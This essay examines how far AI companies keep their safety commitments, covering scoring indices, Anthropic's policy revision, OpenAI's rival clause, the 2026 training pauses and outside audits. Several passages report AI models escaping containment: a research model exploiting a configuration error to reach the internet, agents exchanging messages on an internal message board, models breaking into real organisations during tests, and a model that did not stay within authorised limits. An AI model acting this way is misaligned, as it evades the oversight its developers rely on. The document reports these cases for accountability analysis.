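A company that published a Seoul framework kept that promise even if the framework was poor. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, tried to measure the quality of the twelve frameworks. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

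The scoring criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

| Dimension | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
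| Risk identification | 7% (Microsoft, Naver, Cohere) | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% (Cohere) | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 5% (xAI) | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 7% (Cohere) | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 8% (Cohere) | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues calculated the last column by adding up the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would therefore score 54%, three times the median.

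Governance has the largest gap between the median and the combined best practice. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, but the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies could fix this fairly easily, since banks and airlines have had such roles for decades. Risk analysis is harder to fix, because even the combined best practice reaches only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. In risk identification, none scored above 10% on having a process to find kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet.

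These percentages measure companies' frameworks against a demanding standard, not how much of a promise each company has kept. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach, so Anthropic's 34% means its framework falls well short of what they would expect in aviation. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The paper discloses this and publishes the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether G42 received favourable treatment. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

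The scores also depend on what an assessor counts. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes threats and monitoring more firmly. AI Lab Watch, which also considers safety research and other work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

A company could raise its SaferAI score from 18% to 54% by copying its competitors' best paragraphs, without necessarily changing how its engineers work. California's law now makes this riskier, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

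### Reports that came late

xAI's framework committed it to share evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. xAI could point out that its framework remained a draft until August, although the Seoul deadline had passed five months before Grok 4's release.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental, which gave it a reason to treat the model card as not yet due. In the White House commitments, companies promised a report on each significant public release but set no deadline, so Google could publish weeks after the release and still claim to have kept its promise.

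A yes-or-no score does not show this kind of delay. Under Wang and colleagues' method, a company that publishes a report months after a release earns the same point as one that publishes on release day, provided the report appears before the cutoff date for evidence.

### Two broader indices

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, which runs from 0 for an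 F to 4 for an A.

No company scored above a C+. The table shows the results alongside the two earlier scorings. It leaves out Alibaba Cloud (0.87, D-) and DeepSeek (0.47, F) because they signed neither set of commitments.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 (C+) |
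| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 (D+) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Did not sign | No framework | 0.88 (D-) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 (F) |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | No framework | 0.33 (F) |

One passage of the institute's report gives OpenAI a C+, but the company's score of 2.28 would be a C if rounded down, as the institute does with its other grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported a C.

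Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in all three columns. All three groups of assessors relied heavily on the same public documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used different sources. A company that publishes a lot will tend to score well with all of them.

The index covers more than promises. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute organised that statement, so the indicator partly measures agreement with the institute's own campaign. But it had little effect on the ranking. Z.ai's chief executive was the only company leader to sign, and Z.ai still got a D for information sharing, the area that contains this indicator.

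Changes in rank between editions are also hard to interpret. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, but it had stopped answering the survey, and the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use. xAI may have become less careful, or it may have fallen because the experts had less information from it and the new indicators counted against it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only openness, scoring companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build a model, what the model can do and how people use it. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025. The average score was 40, well down from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14, among the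 lowest results since the index began. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reported that neither company shared any information about the data behind its models, their risks or what it did to reduce those risks.

The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than the other nine. They earned about five times as many points for disclosing how they build their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy. But with only four companies in the group, one unusually open firm could raise the average a lot.

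### What does a point measure?

Most of these points measure disclosure or written policy, which can be far from what a company does. One of Wang and colleagues' indicators, for example, is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats.

Suppose one developer requires two people to approve any access to its weights, records each access and investigates anything odd. It publishes none of this because the details would help a thief, so it scores 0. A second developer scores 1 because it states in its public security policy that it has an insider threat programme, even though that programme is one part-time employee who hasn't opened the alerts for months.

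In the real scoring, only Anthropic earned this point, because its security standard mentioned such a programme. The other 15 companies may have no programme, or may have a good one they haven't disclosed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. But they argue that companies making public promises should also show publicly how they keep them.

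They also gave credit for a good step even when a company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

The SaferAI scores have a similar weakness. A company earns credit for defining a threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, and for promising an outside audit even if it later hires a weak auditor.

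The Future of Life Institute comes closer to measuring conduct because its experts also consider how models behave on benchmarks and how companies respond to harm. They could therefore compare some policies with events. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't treat whistleblowers as their policies said they would. Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, for example, but the company had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. An assessor who read only the policy would have missed this decoupling.

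On most other points, the institute has to rely on what the companies report. It recorded that Anthropic had "substantially implemented" its safety framework because Anthropic said so in its survey response. The institute calls its inability to check such claims a significant limitation.

The Hugging Face breach shows how much undisclosed information can matter when experts score companies. The institute's experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its broad range of tests and work with outside testers. An OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board about a week before the institute's evidence cutoff on 3 June, but the experts couldn't have known because OpenAI hadn't told anyone outside the company.

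### Does ranking punish candour?

When researchers presented a draft scoring system for the Hiroshima reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants objected strongly. According to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, they feared that simple rankings would distort companies' incentives, discourage them from taking part and lead them to report for show rather than to be open. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* supports their objections and argues that companies deserve credit for publishing even a modest report, and that any evaluation should be qualitative and consider each company's situation.

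The objection is partly right, because candid answers attract criticism here just as they do in the Hiroshima reports. OpenAI was the only company whose survey answers explained how its outside tests related to its own staff's use of a model. It said that outside testers had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess such risks before wide internal use. Companies that gave no answer avoided that criticism, even if their practice was the same or worse.

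xAI's decision to stop answering the survey also fits the worry about participation, although nobody has established why it stopped. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer either.

The reply is that good practice earns a company nothing extra unless readers can compare companies. In the earlier worked example, sceptical readers' trust in an unchecked report was worth only $5 million to the company. A careful company that spent $4 million on a real safeguard and $1 million on the report would break even, while a company that wrote only the report would gain $4 million. If a ranking showed readers which company had the safeguard, the careful company would earn the full $10 million and keep $5 million of it, and the other would lose the $1 million it spent on its report.

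Stelling and colleagues give further reasons to compare companies. If one developer already publishes detailed thresholds, its competitors can't easily claim that doing so is impractical. Repeated scores also show when a company weakens its policy. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators.

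The evidence on AI developers is less encouraging. The transparency index has scored them since 2023, yet their average score fell in 2025. This doesn't prove that ranking failed, because a change in the companies or questions covered can also move the average. Rankings may also work indirectly, through campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite a study that found that scores from an older index of technology and telecommunications companies gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information to use.

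The reply is stronger than the objection, but only for rankings that can measure good practice. A ranking of documents mostly rewards the company that writes the best document, as the participants in Tokyo feared. Assessors could reduce the penalty for candour by grading openness and practice separately on each question. OpenAI's answer about its outside tests would then earn full marks for openness and low marks for the timing of the tests, while a company that left the question blank would get no marks for either.

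## What happens when a commitment becomes costly to keep?

A company gives up little by publishing a policy or joining a forum, so most of these scores are poor evidence of whether it will keep a promise that would delay a product. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew such a promise before having to delay a product to keep it. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work, mostly without a rule requiring them to.

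### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic explicitly committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as the research organisation GovAI notes in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

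Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding standard, which requires a strong argument that a model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

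An appendix sets out when Anthropic still promises to delay. The last row of the table is an inference from the other three.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
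| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | "Significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind | Nothing |

"Highly capable" here refers only to a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Version 3.0 measured this acceleration as fitting two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. A model that only helped a novice make a biological weapon would not trigger either promise to delay. For that risk, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its current protections, and it expects to meet the industry standard but doesn't guarantee that it will.

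The two promises to delay will also rarely apply. One applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, but Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The other requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and most of them publish too little to provide it.

Anthropic's reason for giving up the pledge was a collective action problem. The total risk depends on several developers, and if one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

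The old rules may have been close to placing a new demand on Anthropic. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research, though it decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to show how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The timing makes it harder to treat the policy change as routine, though it doesn't prove why Anthropic made it.

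Anthropic can say in its defence that it always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that openly weakening a promise is more honest than breaking it. It also took on new duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must acknowledge when a model poses a high absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk already posed by rivals' models. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on that comparison, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

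Critics doubt that reports can replace a rule. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, values the risk reports he has read, some of which he found embarrassing for the companies, but he doesn't see how to specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. The Frontier Safety Roadmap has a similar limit, since Anthropic calls its goals "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress. In October, for example, it declared that it had met a goal on finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it had compared its automated system with the results of its rewards programme for outsiders. Anthropic chose this test and judged the result itself, though the achievement may be real.

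The critics are right that the main loss is Anthropic's old pledge not to release a dangerous model. The company now has to use a Risk Report to explain a decision to release one.

### Smaller amendments

The February rewrite was the largest of several changes, which Anthropic records in a public changelog.

| Date | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three | The shorter interval led to rushed tests |
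| March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching it | Thresholds don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | A security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks are a likelier route to misuse |
| July 2026 | The threshold for automated research doesn't count AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes | The threshold should capture runaway self-improvement |
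| July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, see fully unredacted Risk Reports | Some of the material is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

Each reason is plausible on its own, and some other amendments made the policy stricter. But Anthropic made several of the changes when the old wording was inconvenient. It doubled the interval between tests after finishing one round three days late, a lapse it disclosed itself. In May 2025, it narrowed the security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

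The July 2026 change could matter soon because the threshold for automated research also determines when Anthropic's promises to delay apply. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. A small change in the definition could therefore decide whether the promises apply, although the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which covers AI progress more broadly and uses an older baseline.

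Anthropic's board must approve amendments after consulting the trust. But the company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object first.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its safety requirements if a careless rival releases a dangerous model. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

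The 2025 framework still appears to be in force. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it, but the company seems to have published new practices alongside the framework instead. OpenAI isn't known to have used the clause, and it promised to say so publicly if it did.

If OpenAI lowers its safeguards in response to a rival, it must still keep them stronger than the rival's, which makes a downward spiral less likely than critics might fear. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards rated 3. OpenAI could drop to 4. If the rival had the same clause, it could not use OpenAI's drop to justify going below 3. But a more careful company would still have lowered its safeguards most of the way to the level of the least careful one.

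The condition that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase is weaker than it looks. Once one dangerous model is on sale, each additional one adds less danger than the one before. Each company could truthfully claim that its own release made little difference, even as the total risk kept growing.

### When the sponsor leaves office

The White House commitments lost their sponsor when Donald Trump won the 2024 election. For *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep them. Only three clearly stood by them: Inflection said its commitments remained, Scale AI said it intended to follow through, and Nvidia said nothing had changed.

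OpenAI and Amazon talked about working with the new administration but did not promise to keep the commitments. Salesforce described its general approach to safety, and IBM used its answer to oppose mandatory outside audits. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and the article includes no answer from the other seven, including Google and Meta.

The commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them, so a change of president didn't release the companies. Keeping them would have taken little extra work, because many described what the companies were already doing. But repeating a pledge made under a Democratic president was harder once a Republican held office. A company's silence doesn't prove that it stopped its tests, and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought it unlikely that companies would stop investing in the same issues.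 Still, customers and staff have less reason to rely on a promise that a company won't repeat when asked directly.

### The pauses of 2026

| Step | Known cost | Reason the company gave | Did an earlier promise require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, summer | Two weeks, and a longer delay to its largest planned run | The Hugging Face breach; Astra's possible Critical rating | In part |
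| OpenAI pauses work with its most capable models, September | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | Not on this scale |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A product launch | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Possibly |
| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training, August | Several weeks for the training | To improve alignment and security | No |
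| Anthropic delays the initial training of its next model, November | At least six weeks | To meet a higher standard of safety | No |

**OpenAI's summer pause.** Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research systems for any run that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

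The Preparedness Framework's rule on models forecast to reach Critical applied only to Astra. But OpenAI also paused training on other models, and said its new approach "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The incident therefore explains more of the pause than the earlier promise does.

Public pressure probably also contributed. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive (Fortune, 2026). But by 30 July, Sam Altman had said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

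In September, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI's new rule on severe alerts covered only the activity that triggered the alert, so the company did more than the rule required. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company saying that it resumed this work on 1 October.

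OpenAI used the time to make repairs. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline environments for training, which the company tested by having its strongest models try to escape. The models found previously unknown software flaws and routes to the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting. OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough. METR and Redwood Research had separately found other weaknesses in its internal systems. They had not verified the fixes when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart.

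The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. No company has come closer to providing the most persuasive kind of evidence, which would be a commercial product held back because of the company's own tests while competitors kept releasing theirs. But OpenAI had published no threshold for how reliably a model must stay within its limits, so the decision could have followed from the framework's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk or from ordinary caution about selling a product that might attack a customer's systems. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which reduced the loss from holding back the new model.

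Anthropic announced its August measures on the 31st, after disclosing that its own models had broken into real organisations during tests. No such disclosure prompted its November decision to move the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from that month to January. According to the essay passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before training the next generation. Amodei said it would wait longer if progress was unsatisfactory.

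Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the delays "costly", but also reports that the company had kept releasing new models in recent months, including updates to its best ones. How much the release pause costs Anthropic therefore depends on what it counts as a new frontier model.

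Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had started trading on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but it makes it harder to argue that shareholders always punish a delay.

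This delay went beyond what Anthropic's remaining promises required. Still, most of these steps dealt with dangers to the companies themselves, such as stolen weights, lawsuits and models that attack outsiders from company systems. The Seoul promise was written for the case where a model that behaves as intended might help a stranger build a weapon, and no company is publicly known to have given up months of revenue for that reason.

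### The competition argument

Anthropic's case for conditional promises belongs to a wider argument that companies make about competition:

1. Pausing costs a company time.
2. Its rivals are close enough to overtake it in that time.
3. At least one of those rivals is less careful.
4. The world is less safe if the less careful company leads, partly because the careful one loses the money and influence it needs for safety work.
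5. A company that pauses alone therefore fails to reduce the danger and may increase it.
6. Everyone can see this in advance, so nobody believes an unconditional promise to pause. A credible promise must depend on what rivals do.

Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. The table shows made-up payoffs for one company.

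| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

Continuing is better for the company whatever the rival does, because the company gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival stops, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped.

Cooperation becomes easier if the companies face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each agrees to pause but will continue forever once the other cheats. Cheating gains a company 1 now (4 − 3) and loses it 2 in every later round (3 − 1). If the company values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when 2*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1, which means *d* is at least one third. But this fails if companies can't detect each other's cheating, or if a company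 believes the next round will decide the race for good, because later rounds would then not matter. Some developers fear that a model able to improve itself could give its maker a lead nobody else can close.

The premises about rivals are the most doubtful. OpenAI released Astra within weeks of its August pause, and investors reacted well to Anthropic's delay, so companies seem able to withstand short pauses. A year-long pause would be a much harder test. The argument also assumes that a company can tell that it is more careful than its rivals. Every developer has a reason to think it is, and if they all do, each will continue development to protect the world from the others.

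In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives another reply, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could make careful practices advantageous even without an agreement. But thezvi objects that this strategy requires Anthropic to stay near the front, which also encourages everyone else to race.

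Amodei considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise makes no exception for rivals, but it also includes no test for when it applies, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it did.

### Slowing down together

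If the competition argument is right, companies should want an agreement that lets them all slow down. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said as much in June, arguing that a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

In September, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, democratic governments and industry jointly governing the pace of AI, and American coordination with China on safety while export controls continue. Companies could take the first step on their own, as Anthropic did, but the other two need governments. The plan included no trigger or duration for a slowdown.

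His November essay went further and proposed a law that would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless their safety had improved to match. Such a law could change the values in the table so that continuing carried a guaranteed penalty worth more than 1. Pausing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and a company could make a credible unconditional promise because keeping it would be in its interest.

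Until such a law exists, Anthropic has adopted a modest "speed limit" of its own. It will not use a model that advances the frontier in research on future models for 14 days after training it, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

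An agreement would also have to ensure that each company learns promptly when another resumes training. OpenAI restarted its frontier training on 1 October and published its account of the restart on 23 October. A competitor that had paused alongside it and waited for that account would have lost three weeks of training.

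## Who outside the company can check or enforce a commitment?

If companies agreed to slow down together, each would need to know that the others had done so. A customer who relies on one company's safety promise also needs to know whether the company is keeping it. Both need verification, a check of a company's claims that doesn't depend on the company's word. An external auditor can provide it by assessing the company's controls or models and reporting the findings. But an auditor can't make the company change anything, so someone else, usually a regulator or a court, has to act on the findings.

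### What can an auditor examine?

Most outside assessments of AI companies still rely on public information and products that anyone can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much deeper audits, in which outsiders see confidential material and compare a company's conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

| What the auditor examines | Access the auditor needs | Question the auditor can answer |
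|---|---|---|
| Documents | Unredacted safety cases, release checklists, escalation logs, records of past incidents | Did the company follow its own procedure? |
| Controls | Monitoring records, and permission to switch safeguards off and attack them | Do the safeguards work? |
| Models | Several versions of a model, with and without filters; for deeper audits, the model's internals | What can the model do, and is it the one customers use? |
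| Staff | Interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams | Does daily practice match the policy? |

Interviews are probably the quickest way to find decoupling. OpenAI's 2025 report alone would have given an auditor little reason to doubt the company's monitoring, but employees who had complained about the monitoring could have told the auditor where to look.

An audit can be accurate about one product and still be misleading about the company. For example, an audit of ChatGPT in June 2026 could have found it well controlled while agents were exchanging messages inside OpenAI's research network. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an "abstraction error" and recommend auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and the models it uses only internally. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because a company may change a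 filter or give a model a new tool.

### How much assurance does an audit give?

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in the result:

- **AAL-1** covers one system and usually takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors test the model, read a limited set of internal documents and rely heavily on what the company tells them.
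- **AAL-2** takes months at least. The auditors also read governance records, interview staff and rerun some of the company's own tests.
- **AAL-3** lasts for years, with full access to the models and authority to examine any area of concern.
- **AAL-4** is continuous and aims to detect a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors.

In January 2026, the best existing practice reached only AAL-1, and the top two levels were not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Auditors at these two levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to find fraud, so a favourable report is weak evidence about a company that is willing to lie. The White House Accord requires an outside auditor but doesn't specify a level, so a signatory could probably comply by having a few controls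 assessed over a few weeks.

Even with better access, an auditor can more easily confirm that a company ran the test it promised than establish that the test predicts what the model will do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings the testers tried.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

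ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An outside certifier checks that the organisation has a working management system, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a way to correct faults. Anthropic lists such a certification.

The certificate doesn't establish that any particular model is safe, that a company's thresholds are strict enough, or that the company kept its Seoul promises. Two developers could both be certified with very different limits on how much help their models may give with a biological weapon. The uncertain benefits of compulsory certification under Responsible Care are another reason for caution. Still, the standard could help with internal audit, a weak point in most of the frameworks that SaferAI scored, because companies need internal audits to meet the standard properly.

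### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses?

The company under audit usually chooses the auditor and decides what the auditor may see, and it often pays for the audit. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the next contract to a more lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping around, and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers.

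Listed companies also pay their own financial auditors. But in the United States, a public board supervises those auditors and can bar them from the work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

Donations can replace an evaluator's fees, and METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 (METR, 2026). But evaluators still depend on companies for access to unreleased models. METR and Redwood's reviewers admitted to feeling pressure from this dependence when they wrote about the Hugging Face breach.

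Even so, METR has published criticism of a company it depends on for access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. It objected to a survey on how people used the model, citing its sample size and framing among other problems. Anthropic did not cut off METR's access afterwards, and METR reviewed parts of the company's next report in the autumn.

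The May review also shows how quickly an assessment can go out of date. METR noted that the report and the review applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic had already announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview in April.

A company could also show reviewers one document and publish another. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it examined an unredacted version from February and a revised one from March. It promised to update its review if the public text changed in ways that affected its opinion.

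Reviews like these check a developer's own argument, and the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes them from assessments in which outsiders apply their own methods. METR also did some of this second kind of work, in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk that agents used inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. The assessment period ended on 16 March, about ten weeks before OpenAI's staff saw the message board.

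### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since signed quite different agreements.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk staff | Findings without approval; Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
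| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Narrow | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
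| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models and staff | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the closest to the September promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks but admits the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that METR can only publish its findings, while a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank.

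Anthropic's first named partner was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet this standard because of the joint business group.

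OpenAI's agreements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. METR had proposed a broader survey, but will instead examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is a large omission for anyone who wants to know whether a promise changed the company's conduct. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so later agreements may go further.

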